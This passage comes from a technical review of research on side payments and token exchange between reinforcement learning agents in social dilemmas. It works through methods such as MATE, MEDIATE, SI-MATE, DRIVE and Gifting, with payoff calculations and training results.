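These results are good evidence that people will pay others to cooperate if a computer enforces the promises. They are weaker evidence about purely self-interested players, because the students' reactions to equal and minimal offers suggest that they also cared about fairness. The students could also see each offer before they acted, whereas an independent learner has to discover from experience that cooperating now earns a higher reward.

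### Payments between learning algorithms

Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, study players who let no-regret learning agents play for them. Over many rounds, such an agent earns on average at least about as much as it would have by repeating any single action against the same moves by the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without payments, this means the agents defect in almost every round.

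Each agent belongs to a user, who sets its payment policy before play starts. The policy lists how much the agent will pay each of the other agents after every possible combination of actions. It stays fixed long enough for the agents to learn to respond to it. Payments come out of the user's own earnings and cannot exceed a large cap, and all users know the game's payoffs.

The main result is that, in a broad class of games, if nobody is paying, at least one user can earn more by starting to pay. This class includes every finite game in which learners could settle on an outcome worse for the group than the game's best Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. A user who benefits from that equilibrium can move the agents there almost for free, just as an outside party can, because the promised payments fall due only when agents depart from it, and they do this less and less as they learn.

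In the Prisoner's Dilemma the payer has to spend money in every round. Kolumbus and colleagues find an equilibrium in which only one user pays. When the payer's agent defects and the other agent cooperates, the payer's agent pays slightly more than the other loses by cooperating. The payer's agent also promises the largest allowed payment whenever it cooperates itself, so it learns to defect. This is the hand-tying manoeuvre described above, and the cap on payments keeps the other user from undoing it.

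With the standard payoffs, the payer gets just under −1 and the recipient just over −2. Without payments, both would get −2, so the payer takes nearly all of the benefit. The pair's total of −3 is halfway between the totals for mutual defection (−4) and mutual cooperation (−2).

The payer does not go on to buy mutual cooperation because it would gain nothing. Its own agent would also have to cooperate, earning −1, and paying its partner 1 would leave it with −2. Kolumbus and colleagues prove a general condition for when one user can profit by paying for an outcome. The increase in the group's total must be larger than the sum of what the other players need. Each needs the difference between its current payoff and the best it could get if everyone else acted as the payer wants. Mutual cooperation raises the total by 2, from −4 to −2. The partner also needs 2, because it now gets −2 and could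 get 0 by defecting against a cooperator, so nothing is left for the payer.

The users can reach mutual cooperation if both pay. Kolumbus and colleagues list only two equilibria, one for each user as the sole payer, but a short calculation with the standard payoffs gives a third. In it, each user promises 1 + ε for the other's cooperation, where ε is a small amount. Cooperation is then dominant, so both agents learn to cooperate and get −1.

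Suppose user 1 switches to a different policy and its agent then cooperates in a fraction q of rounds. Agent 2 could still get at least −2 + q(1 − ε) by always defecting, so a no-regret learner will earn about that much or more. The pair's total cannot exceed −3 + q. Subtracting agent 2's minimum from this maximum leaves user 1 with at most −1 + εq, so user 1 gains no more than ε by switching.

The theory does not determine which of these equilibria users would reach, and Kolumbus and colleagues deliberately leave out how users find their policies. Their result supports the claim that a well-informed user would want its agent to pay, but not the claim that the agent would learn to pay by trial and error. An agent that tried paying would lose reward immediately and benefit only after its partner had learned to respond.

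In any two-player game, an equilibrium with payments leaves neither player worse off than if nobody paid. A player made worse off could return the other's payments and stop making its own, which would restore the original game. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players, because a player cannot cancel payments between two others.

Cooperation among the agents can also hurt someone who is not playing. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Kolumbus and colleagues show that the agent with the highest value for the item can pay the others a tiny amount to bid zero, so that it wins for almost nothing and the auctioneer's revenue falls towards zero. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. With two bidders, the stronger does best by offering the weaker bidder half of the weaker bidder's value to bid zero, which cuts the auctioneer's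 revenue by more than half. Kolumbus and colleagues simulated 100,000 of these first-price auctions with a standard no-regret algorithm, and the distribution of bids closely matched the prediction.

Bots already make such payments in blockchain markets to have their trades processed ahead of others. Kolumbus and colleagues point out that some of the trading strategies this allows would be illegal in traditional markets.

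## Experiments with a fixed token in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game

*Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2022) introduced Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), a protocol in which agents pay according to a built-in rule. MATE agents know only their own observations and rewards, whereas the users in Kolumbus and colleagues' model know the game and choose what to pay. Phan and colleagues published an extended version of the paper in 2024 with more experiments and a discussion of the protocol's limits.

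### The MATE protocol

After every time step, each agent tests whether its situation has stayed the same or improved. Phan and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, MI, and tried two ways of measuring it. The reward-based test is

MI(r) = r − r̄

where r is the reward and r̄ is the average of the agent's shaped rewards so far in the episode. The temporal-difference test is

MI(r) = r + γV(τ′) − V(τ)

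where V(τ) is the agent's learned estimate of the reward still to come, given its history τ, and τ′ is its history one step later. The discount factor γ, which is 0.95 in both games, gives later rewards less weight. If an agent expected 5 points, received 1 and now expects 5 again, its MI is 1 + 4.75 − 5 = 0.75.

An agent passes either test if MI is zero or more. Phan and colleagues count zero as a pass to encourage agents to keep cooperating when nothing has changed.

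The agents then exchange tokens in two phases. In the request phase, each agent whose environment reward passes the test sends a token worth x to all its neighbours, which in these two games are all the other agents. In the response phase, each recipient adds the token to its own environment reward and repeats the test. If the sum passes, the recipient accepts the request and sends back +x. If it fails, the token was not enough to compensate the recipient, so the recipient rejects the request and sends back −x.

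An agent's shaped reward is then

r + max(tokens received) + min(replies received)

where a term is zero if the agent received nothing of that kind. The maximum is therefore 0 or x, and the minimum is −x, 0 or x. The shaped reward is lowest, at r − x, when an agent receives no tokens and at least one rejection. It is highest, at r + 2x, when the agent receives a token and all its neighbours accept its own. These limits do not depend on the number of neighbours. As the algorithm in Phan and colleagues' preprint shows, agents train both their policies and their value estimates on the shaped reward.

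MATE imitates tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A MATE agent starts with a friendly act, since a request is always positive, and answers harm immediately by rejecting the request. Unlike tit-for-tat, MATE works when agents cannot see each other's actions, because its test uses only an agent's own information and the tokens it receives.

### One step in the Coin Game

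Suppose agent A can take B's coin or leave it for B. The token is 1, and both agents use the temporal-difference test. For simplicity, assume their value estimates are zero before and after the step, as they might be early in training.

| | A takes B's coin | A leaves it and B collects it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment rewards | A: 1, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 1 |
| Does A send a token? | Yes, since 1 ≥ 0 | Yes, since 0 ≥ 0 |
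| Does B send a token? | No, since −2 < 0 | Yes, since 1 ≥ 0 |
| B's reply to A | −1, since −2 + 1 < 0 | +1, since 1 + 1 ≥ 0 |
| A's reply to B | None | +1, since 0 + 1 ≥ 0 |
| A's shaped reward | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B's shaped reward | −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

Without tokens, A gets 1 for taking the coin and 0 for leaving it. With tokens, it gets 0 for taking the coin and 2 for leaving it.

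The incentive is smaller if the agents already expect to do well. If both value estimates are 5 before and after the step, A still gets 0 for taking the coin. When A leaves it, A's environment reward of 0 no longer passes the test, so A sends no token, but it still receives B's token and ends up with 1. If the estimates exceed 20, even the 1 point from a coin fails the test, so A sends no token when it takes B's coin. B then has no token to reject, and A keeps the full point. High expectations can therefore remove the penalty, though they should fall again once the tokens stop arriving.

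With four agents, the penalty can also affect agents that have done nothing wrong. Suppose A takes C's coin, B and D collect nothing, and all value estimates are zero. A, B and D all pass the test and send tokens. C rejects all three, because −2 + 1 is below zero. A ends up with 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, less than the 2 it would get by leaving the coin, but B and D also lose out, ending up with 0 instead of 2. C does not need to know who took its coin, which suits a game where agents cannot tell the others' colours apart.

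Phan and colleagues chose the minimum over the replies so that acceptances from several neighbours cannot offset a rejection from one that the agent has harmed. In this example, A's replies add up to +1, so a sum would leave A with a positive response despite C's rejection. However, a learner reacts to differences in reward, and here the difference is the same under both rules. When one of three neighbours switches from accepting to rejecting, the sum falls from 3x to x and the minimum falls from x to −x, so the sender loses 2x either way. A clearer advantage of the minimum and maximum is that they keep the shaped reward within fixed limits as the group grows.

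### How Phan and colleagues trained the agents

Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times. Each run lasted 5,000 epochs of 10 episodes, with 150 steps per episode, for a total of 7.5 million steps. Each agent had its own policy network and value network, both with two hidden layers of 64 units.

The experiments compared the two versions of MATE with naive learning, random play, zero-sum Gifting, Gifting from a replenishable budget, and LIO. A gift was worth 1, like MATE's token. LIO agents could give each other up to 3 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the Coin Game.

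Phan and colleagues tuned the shared settings for LIO and naive learning and then used the same values for MATE, so the choice of settings did not favour MATE. However, they took LIO's results in the Prisoner's Dilemma from its original paper. They did the same for LOLA, a method from Foerster and colleagues in which each agent takes into account how its actions will change what its partner learns. Comparisons with these published results are less exact than comparisons between agents trained in the same experiment.

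### Results

| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Two-agent Coin Game | Four-agent Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, temporal-difference test | Among the three most efficient | Highest efficiency and own-coin rate | Highest efficiency and own-coin rate |
| LIO | Among the three most efficient | Second in efficiency | Second in efficiency |
| MATE, reward-based test | Mutual defection | Fourth in efficiency, own-coin rate near chance | Less efficient than random play, own-coin rate near chance |
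| Both versions of Gifting | Mutual defection | Similar to random play | Less efficient than random play |
| Naive learning | Mutual defection | Similar to random play | Less efficient than random play |

LOLA was one of the three most efficient methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma. MATE outperformed LIO only in the Coin Game, where agents have to learn sequences of moves.

In the four-agent game, MATE agents had an average own-coin rate of at least 0.5 across tests with and without communication failures, while LIO agents averaged between 0.3 and 0.4. Chance is 0.25, and a group breaks even at 0.5. LIO agents therefore collected their own coins more often than chance, but as a group they still lost between 0.2 and 0.4 points per coin.

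Altmann and colleagues later reproduced the main result when they tested DRIVE, training MATE with a token of 1 in 20 runs of 4,000 epochs. MATE and DRIVE had the highest own-coin rates in the two-agent Coin Game. They were also the most cooperative methods with four agents, with DRIVE slightly ahead.

MATE's advantage shrinks in larger groups. In the experiments for MEDIATE, a version of MATE that adjusts the token's size, Altmann and colleagues also trained six agents on a seven-by-seven board. Chance is about 0.17 in this game, and the averages over eight runs were as follows:

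| Method, six-agent Coin Game | Final own-coin rate |
|---|---|
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.39 |
| LIO | 0.17 |
| Gifting, either version | 0.16 |
| Naive learning | 0.16 |

MATE was the only one of these methods to do clearly better than chance. But its agents had been more cooperative earlier in training, and at a rate of 0.39 the group loses 0.22 points per coin. The original two-agent result therefore does not fully hold with six agents, at least with a token of 1.

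Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, tried MATE with a different kind of learner, Q-learning agents that estimate the value of each action directly and use a simulated quantum circuit in place of the usual neural network. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they trained pairs of agents for 2,000 episodes of 50 rounds, with 15 runs per method and a token of 1. With the temporal-difference test, both agents cooperated in more than 87 per cent of rounds. With the reward-based test, cooperation levelled off at a moderate rate. Agents without payments and agents with zero-sum Gifting ended in mutual defection.

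The paper gives each test's formula under the other test's name. This is probably an error in the text rather than in the code, because the paper's results agree with those of Phan and colleagues on which test works better.

These experiments make it unlikely that MATE succeeded only because of one particular set of runs or one learning algorithm. They are not fully independent, because they all share authors with the 2024 paper on MATE.

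### Efficiency and unequal shares

In the two-agent Coin Game, LIO was about as efficient as LOLA in the end but had a lower own-coin rate. Phan and colleagues infer that one LIO agent collects most of the coins while paying the other to go elsewhere. An agent with the board to itself could collect coins quickly, which might make up for taking more coins of the wrong colour.

Part of this inference follows from the scoring. A pair's efficiency is the number of coins it collects times (2 × own-coin rate − 1), so if two pairs are equally efficient, the one with the lower rate must have collected more coins. For example, a pair that collects 40 coins at a rate of 0.8 scores 24 points, as does a pair that collects 60 coins at a rate of 0.7.

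A rate of 0.7 does not show whether one agent collected most of the coins. If one agent took every coin, half would match its colour and the pair's combined score would be zero, however many there were. At a rate of 0.7, red could be taking all the red coins and 60 per cent of the blue ones, which would give it 80 per cent of all coins. But the rate and the efficiency would be the same if each agent took 30 per cent of the other's coins. Distinguishing these cases would require counting each agent's coins separately.

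Phan and colleagues interpret the reward-based version of MATE similarly, suggesting that one agent learns to reach more coins without learning to distinguish their colours. This may well happen, but it cannot explain a higher efficiency by itself, because extra coins add nothing to a pair's score when the own-coin rate is 0.5.

### Why the reward-based test fails

Phan and colleagues say the reward-based test fails because it uses only the immediate reward. In most steps of the Coin Game, nobody collects a coin and every reward is zero. The test then compares zero with the agent's average reward, so its result is the same whether the other agent is heading for its own coin or someone else's.

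The temporal-difference test can respond earlier. Suppose A moves next to B's coin and will reach it first. B has lost nothing yet, but a well-trained value estimate falls because B is now likely to lose 2 points. B may therefore stop sending tokens to A, or reject A's token if the expected loss is large enough. A then has a reason to avoid the moves that lead to taking the coin. This depends on good value estimates, which agents can learn only if they have explored enough of the game.

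This explanation fits the Coin Game better than the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every action brings an immediate reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tokens seem to cause trouble by raising the agents' expectations, as described earlier. Suppose two agents with a token of 1 cooperate in every round. Their first exchange of tokens raises each agent's reward from −1 to +1 for that round. After t rounds, each agent's average reward is −1 + 2/t, which stays above −1 for the rest of the episode. An ordinary reward of −1 no longer passes the test, so the agents stop rewarding each other for cooperating.

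If one of them now defects, it receives 0 and sends a token. Its victim has −3 + 1 = −2 and rejects the token, so the defector ends up with −1, the same as if it had cooperated. After two such defections, the victim's average has fallen back to −1. The next round of mutual cooperation then passes the victim's test, and the victim sends a token to the defector, which has thus gained a point by exploiting its partner without losing any reward itself.

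This calculation shows why settled cooperation is unstable under the reward-based test, but it does not imply that agents must end up always defecting, and those of Kölle and colleagues did not.

The value estimate in the temporal-difference test changes more slowly because agents update it only when they train, after a batch of episodes. Tokens that arrive during an episode therefore do not immediately raise the standard for the next one, and they have time to affect the policy before the estimate adjusts. None of the experiments separates this effect from the advantage of looking ahead, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

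### Who pays for the tokens

The strongest objection to MATE as a model of self-interested agents is that its tokens can add reward that neither agent gives up. When B rejects A's token in the worked example, A loses 1 and B gains 1, so the pair's total stays at −1. But when A leaves the coin and B collects it, the environment gives the pair 1 point and the tokens add 4, so the designer is in effect encouraging cooperation with reward from outside the game.

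Efficiency and the own-coin rate both exclude tokens, so the subsidy does not inflate the measured results. But an agent with limited money could not send tokens on these terms.

Phan and colleagues reply that many other methods are not budget-balanced either and that MATE at least limits the imbalance. With N agents, its tokens can add at most 2Nx to the group's reward in one step, because no agent gains more than 2x. They give N²x as the worst case for methods that add up all incoming payments.

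This is an improvement for large groups. With 12 agents and a token of 1, MATE's limit is 24 and the other formula's is 144. With two agents, both formulas give 4, but the second also counts payments from agents to themselves. Without those, two agents that each make one payment of size x add only 2x, half of MATE's limit. The reply is therefore weakest in the two-agent games where MATE works best.

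The limit is also large compared with what the agents can earn. In the two-agent Coin Game, the pair can collect at most one coin per step and earn at most 150 points in an episode, while tokens can add up to 600 points. The trained agents probably exchanged fewer tokens than this, but a limit of four times the largest possible score does not ensure that the subsidy is small.

More importantly, a limit on the subsidy does not show whether cooperation depends on it. If A had to pay B 1 point for taking B's coin, and all other payments cancelled out, A would get 0 whether it took the coin or left it. With a token of 1, A's whole incentive to leave the coin therefore comes from the subsidy. A balanced payment of 1.5 would restore the incentive, because A would lose half a point by taking the coin. This suggests that MATE could work without a subsidy if the token were somewhat larger, but none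 of these experiments included such a version.

Zero-sum Gifting, the closest comparison to MATE, failed in both games. Gifting with a separate budget failed too, so the zero-sum result does not show that cooperation needs a subsidy. Both versions also differ from MATE in two ways unrelated to where the reward comes from, since their agents cannot penalise each other and have to learn to give.

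## Experiments on the size of the token

Most of the training results above come from experiments with a token of 1. When researchers varied the size, they found that MATE works well only within a narrow range.

### What happens when the size changes

Phan and colleagues trained MATE agents in the four-agent Coin Game with tokens of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, running each size 20 times. A token of 1 gave the highest efficiency and own-coin rate. With every other size, the agents were less efficient than LIO agents and agents moving at random, but more efficient than naive learners.

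With tokens of 0.5 and 2, the agents had a higher own-coin rate than random agents but lower efficiency. This can happen because trained agents reach more coins, and when the own-coin rate is below 0.5, each additional coin lowers the group's total on average.

In their work on MEDIATE, Altmann and colleagues tried eleven token sizes from 0 to 8 with two, four and six agents, using five random seeds. A token of 1 produced a lot of cooperation in all three games, but with more agents, 1.5 worked better and the range of sizes that worked became narrower. Phan and colleagues did not try 1.5, so the two sets of results are compatible. Mizuno and colleagues also chose 1.5 when they tuned MATE by hand for the four-agent game.

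Phan and colleagues concluded that the token should equal the highest positive reward in the game. That reward is always 1 in the Coin Game, yet the best token size increased with the number of agents. The larger groups also played on larger boards, which ranged from three-by-three to seven-by-seven, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of more agents from that of more space.

A token of 1 failed in a two-agent game with all rewards multiplied by 0.1, where it is equivalent to a token of 10 in the ordinary game. The smallest nonzero token in the sweep, 0.25, is equivalent to 2.5. The sweep therefore included no token between 0.1 and 0.2, the range that would correspond to the sizes that worked best in the ordinary game.

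Another experiment varied the size of each agent's token. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) gave the most cooperation. The pair (1, 2) gave less than either, and cooperation fell further as the gap widened. The worst pair was (0.25, 0.25), so equal tokens are not enough if both are too small.

When tokens are unequal, the agent with the larger token can exploit its partner while deterring the partner from doing the same. Suppose A's token is 4, B's is 0.25, both agents expect a reward of zero, and each replies with a token of its own size. If A takes B's coin, B has −2 + 4 = 2 after receiving A's token, so it accepts and sends back 0.25, which leaves A with 1.25. If A leaves the coin for B, A gets two tokens of 0.25, a total of 0.5. B gets 1 − 4 = −3 if it takes A's coin and 8 if it leaves it.

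### Why the payoff table misses the limits

According to the MATE payoff table, any token of at least 0.25 should make cooperation dominant with the Coin Game payoffs derived earlier. The experiments contradict this, since a token of 0.25 is too small and a token of 4 is too large.

Part of the gap at the lower end may come from the rules for contested coins. In Altmann and colleagues' description, agents that reach a coin together all collect it. This rule raises the lower limit to 0.5 if every contested coin is a tie, but it doesn't create an upper limit.

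A more important reason is that the table is based on the assumption that the victim always rejects the defector's token, but a victim accepts a token that makes up for its loss. The victim loses 2 points when another agent takes its coin, so a token of about 2 or more removes the penalty.

The table below shows one step in which agent A can take another agent's coin or leave it for its owner. In the first and third rows, all agents expect a reward of zero. In the second, they expect slightly more than zero, so an agent that collects nothing no longer sends a token.

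| | A takes it, x below 2 | A takes it, x above 2 | A leaves it | A does better by leaving it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, zero expectations | 1 − x | 1 + x | 2x | x > 1/3 |
| Two agents, slightly higher expectations | 1 − x | 1 + x | x | 1/2 < x < about 2 |
| Four agents, zero expectations | 1 | 1 + 2x | 2x | 1/2 < x < 2 |

The four-agent game differs because it has bystanders. When A takes C's coin, a bystander's token cancels C's penalty, as in the earlier example, and A keeps the point from the coin. Once the token is large enough for C to accept it too, A receives 2x whether or not it takes the coin, so taking the coin is worth 1 point more than leaving it, as it would be without tokens.

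The lower limit also rises if other agents might take the coin. Suppose A leaves C's coin and B takes it. C then rejects A's token along with everyone else's, and A gets x − x = 0. If this happens half the time, leaving the coin is worth only x on average, so x must exceed 1. If it happens two thirds of the time, x must exceed 1.5. In a larger group, more agents might take the coin, while the upper limit stays at 2. This would explain why the workable range narrows and the best size rises from 1 towards 1.5.

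The calculation fits the main results. With four agents, tokens of 0.5 and 2 worked poorly and tokens of 1 and 1.5 worked well, whereas a pair of agents could still cooperate with a token of 2. But the calculation leaves out the effect of each step on later ones, and it explains results that were already known. A better test would be to predict the limits on token size for a new game, then train agents with tokens inside and outside those limits.

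### Payments to stay away and payments for doing nothing

Phan and colleagues saw one agent in the four-agent Coin Game use large tokens to keep the others away. If that agent takes every coin, each of the others loses 2 points when its own colour comes up, an average of 0.5 per coin. With a token of 2, each also receives at least 2 points per coin from the collector, so it gains at least 1.5 per coin on average without doing anything.

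This benefits the collector only because the tokens it sends are not deducted from its own reward. If it had to pay three agents 2 points each, it would spend 6 points for every coin worth 1 point. These payments to stay away are therefore partly a result of MATE's subsidy, and they should be much rarer in a budget-balanced version.

The size of the token matters less in Harvest than in the Coin Game. With twelve agents, tokens of 0.5, 1 and 2 all gave high efficiency, equality and sustainability (how late in the episode agents are still picking apples). With a token of 0.25, agents could not compensate each other for holding back, so they picked apples greedily and did worse than LIO agents on all three measures.

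With a token of 4, many agents stopped picking apples. Two agents that accept each other's tokens each receive 8 points in one step, while an apple is worth 1. Agents can exchange tokens only with those in their seven-by-seven field of view, so an agent that leaves its neighbours to look for apples may lose far more than it gains. Phan and colleagues infer from the equality and sustainability scores that only agents with nobody nearby kept harvesting greedily. This problem also depends on the subsidy, because two idle agents paying each other 4 would gain nothing if each payment came out of the sender's reward.

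These agents seldom tagged each other, which gave them very high scores for peace. Peace was highest with tokens of 0.25 and 4, the two sizes that gave the worst results on the other measures, so it is a poor indicator of whether a token is the right size.

Another approach is to calculate the necessary payment in advance. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) calculates the minimum reward agents must exchange to resolve a dilemma that unfolds over many steps. Earlier calculations of this kind covered only games simple enough to solve analytically. Knowing the minimum helps keep payments small when they are costly. The methods below instead adjust payments during training.

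### MEDIATE: tokens from value estimates

In MEDIATE, each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and updates it after every epoch of ten episodes. The agent averages its value estimates over each episode and takes the median of the ten averages, V. It then changes its token by

0.1 · (V_new − V_old)/V_old · |r_min|

where r_min is the lowest environment reward it has encountered. If the result would be negative, the token becomes zero. For example, if V rises from 10 to 12 and the worst reward was −2, the token grows by 0.1 · 0.2 · 2 = 0.04. The relative change in V does not depend on the units of reward, while r_min does, so the updates are proportional to the scale of the game.

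The formula does not measure whether the current token is producing cooperation. The token stops changing when the value estimates stop changing, regardless of how the agents are behaving. Fluctuations in the value estimates also push the token upwards. If V rises from 10 to 20 and then falls back to 10, the relative changes are +1 and −0.5, so the token ends up 0.1 higher. Because agents train their value estimates on rewards that include the tokens, a larger token can raise V and so lead to further increases.

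The agents then average their tokens, because unequal ones work badly. They do this by additive secret sharing, which lets each agent learn the average without seeing the others' tokens. Each agent splits its token into random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. In this example, the tokens are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5:

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Token |
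|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.5 | −1.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| From B | 2.0 | 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| From C | −0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

Each agent announces only the sum of the shares it holds. The sums add up to 3, so the average token is 1. With two agents, this method doesn't keep the tokens private, because either agent can work out the other's token from the average and its own.

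Altmann and colleagues tested two versions. In the synchronized version, MEDIATE-S, each agent replaces its token with the average before the next update. In the isolated version, MEDIATE-I, it pays with the average but keeps updating its own token separately. For the same value estimates, both versions produce the same average unless some agent's token hits zero, since adding the same changes to the same total gives the same result. A third version, AutoMATE, leaves out the averaging. The final own-coin rates, averaged over eight seeds, were:

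| Method | Two agents, rewards × 0.1 | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE-S | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.16 |
| MEDIATE-I | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.41 ± 0.16 |
| AutoMATE | 0.86 ± 0.08 | 0.18 ± 0.09 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.03 |
| LIO | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.17 ± 0.11 |
| Naive learning | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.16 ± 0.01 |

The improvement in the scaled-down game is large, but it is little evidence of what the update rule contributes. MEDIATE's starting token of 0.1 is equivalent to a token of 1 in the ordinary game, so its agents began training with a token size already known to work well. MATE's token was ten times larger. A comparison with MATE using a fixed token of 0.1 would show whether the updates contributed anything.

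The six-agent result is less certain. The margin around 0.50 includes MATE's 0.39, and at 0.50 the group only breaks even. MATE also used a token of 1 here, although Altmann and colleagues' sweep had found that 1.5 worked better. The clearest six-agent finding is that averaging helps, since AutoMATE's agents were hardly more cooperative than chance.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game with two and four agents, at least one version of MEDIATE matched or beat MATE. The tokens settled above 1 within about 1,000 epochs. Whichever version settled on the smaller token did better, which suggests that MEDIATE's rule tends to set the token too high.

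Kölle and colleagues also used MEDIATE but got different token sizes. Their quantum Q-learners settled on tokens of around 0.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation reached 73 to 83 per cent, somewhat less than for MATE with a fixed token of 1. The tokens also settled near 0.7 in two games with different incentives: the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The size that MEDIATE finds thus seems to depend heavily on the learning algorithm and its settings, and perhaps less on what the game requires.

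### SI-MATE: tokens from the group's improvement

Mizuno and colleagues call their method SI-MATE, where SI stands for social influence. At each step, every agent tells its neighbours how much better or worse it did than it expected. Each agent adds up these figures, including its own, and subtracts the previous step's total to get a difference, D.

An agent acts on D only if it has just received a positive reward from the environment. If D is zero or positive, the agent sends its neighbours a token worth D. If D is negative, it subtracts 2|D| from its own reward, which Mizuno and colleagues call self-punishment. Recipients accept or reject tokens much as in MATE, but only rejections affect the sender's reward.

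Suppose A can take C's coin, all agents expect zero, and nothing happened on the previous step. If A takes the coin, A is 1 above its expectation and C is 2 below, so D is −1. A punishes itself by 2 and ends up with 1 − 2 = −1. If A leaves the coin and C collects it, D is 1 and C sends everyone a token of 1. A then gets 1, which is 2 more than it gets by taking the coin.

Without self-punishment, A would get 1 either way, which may explain why agents trained without it did not learn to cooperate. If two agents take the wrong coins on consecutive steps, the second goes unpunished, because the total is −1 both times and D, which compares it with the previous step's total, is zero the second time. This should be rare as long as several steps usually pass between coins.

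Mizuno and colleagues trained SI-MATE in the four-agent Coin Game, with five trials per method. SI-MATE was 50 per cent more efficient than MATE with a token of 1, and it learned faster. Its advantage over MATE with a token of 1.5 was slight, and five trials are too few to establish such a small difference. Choosing a better fixed token size could therefore produce most of the improvement.

The main benefit of SI-MATE would be avoiding the search for the right token size. If all rewards grew tenfold, D and the self-punishment would too. Mizuno and colleagues did not test this, since they used only the ordinary Coin Game. SI-MATE is further from self-interest than MATE, because an agent that cared only about its own reward would have no reason to punish itself.

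### DRIVE: payments from reward differences

DRIVE does not use a token size. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends a request, and the payment is the difference between its current reward and its neighbour's average reward. Altmann and colleagues use an average so that agents respond to repeated exploitation rather than to one unlucky step.

With two agents, A's shaped reward depends on who sends a request. In the table below, u is an agent's current reward and ū its average:

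| Who sends a request | A's shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Neither agent | u_A |
| Only A | ū_B |
| Only B | u_A + u_B − ū_A |
| Both agents | u_B + ū_B − ū_A |

An agent that sends a request gives up its current reward. In the Coin Game, average rewards per step are small because the agents collect no coin on most steps. If A takes B's coin, only A sends a request, and A's shaped reward is B's average reward per step, ū_B, which is close to zero. If A leaves the coin and B collects it, A gets about 1, so leaving the coin is clearly better for A.

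But A also gets roughly zero when it collects a coin of its own colour. It benefits only indirectly, because a new coin appears that B may collect. DRIVE agents could therefore learn to leave each other's coins alone without learning to collect their own quickly. Efficiency figures would show whether this happens, but Altmann and colleagues report only the own-coin rate for the Coin Game, which does not measure how quickly agents collect coins.

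To test DRIVE under changing rewards, Altmann and colleagues trained each method for 4,000 epochs under four schedules, with 20 runs each. The last column below gives the size of token in the unchanged game that would be equivalent to MATE's token of 1:

| Schedule | Rewards are multiplied by | Equivalent token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | 1, rising to 5 | 1, falling to 0.2 |
| Exponential decay | 1, falling to 0.018 | 1, rising to 55 |
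| Stepwise increase | 10, rising in steps of 1 to 13 | 0.1, falling to 0.08 |
| Damped cosine | A shrinking wave between 1 and 0 | At least 1, with no upper limit |

The first three schedules had no significant effect on DRIVE. Under the damped cosine, its cooperation dipped when the rewards approached zero, but cooperation quickly recovered. MATE became much less cooperative in every case except Harvest with the linear increase, and sometimes did worse than naive learning. Most of this is predictable from the sweeps, because the equivalent token is outside the range that works for much of the training.

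Learning the payments did not reliably solve the problem. LIO withstood all four schedules in the four-agent Coin Game, where it had produced little cooperation to begin with, but it deteriorated in the other games. Inequity aversion, in which agents lose reward when their earnings differ from others', never beat naive learning in the Coin Game under changing rewards. DRIVE was the only payment method that did better than naive learning in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the two-agent Coin Game. It also beat LOLA and its later version, POLA, in these games, although the figures for LOLA and POLA come from their original papers.

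These tests mostly confirm what the mathematics already implies, because every schedule is a shared rescaling that leaves the order of DRIVE's payoffs unchanged. The changes during training are also mostly gradual. Even in the stepwise schedule, the tenfold increase applies from the start, and the largest later jump is from 10 to 11. A sudden tenfold jump halfway through training would be a harder test, because agents would decide whether to send requests using value estimates learned at the old scale.

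Altmann and colleagues did not compare DRIVE with MEDIATE, SI-MATE or a MATE token rescaled with the rewards. The sweeps, MEDIATE, DRIVE and the quantum experiments all come from overlapping teams centred on LMU Munich. The only results from a separate group are those of Mizuno and colleagues at the Nagoya Institute of Technology, who tested one game with five trials per method.

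## Experiments in which giving is an ordinary action

MATE and DRIVE agents make side payments according to a rule, but *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020), which introduced Gifting, let agents decide whether to make them. Its experiment therefore directly tests whether self-interested learners would choose to give.

### Ten agents in Harvest

Lupu and Precup trained ten deep Q-learners (Q-learning agents with an ordinary neural network) to play Harvest in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent had a tagging beam, which removed its targets from the game for 25 steps. It also had a gifting beam with the same range, which split a gift worth 1 point equally among all the agents it reached. The agents could not tell each other apart.

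The experiment compared agents without gifts to agents under three payment regimes:

| Regime | Cost to the giver | Limit on giving |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 point per gift | None |
| Fixed budget | None | 40 gifts per episode |
| Replenishable budget | None | 1 gift for every 2 apples picked |

For about 1,000 episodes, all four groups did similarly well. Then the agents became better at picking apples and began to strip the map of them. In the group without gifts and in both budget groups, returns collapsed from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. The zero-sum group had only a small dip and reached its best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. Lupu and Precup count gifts as part of an agent's return, which can only raise the budget groups' returns, so their collapse was at least as severe as those returns show.

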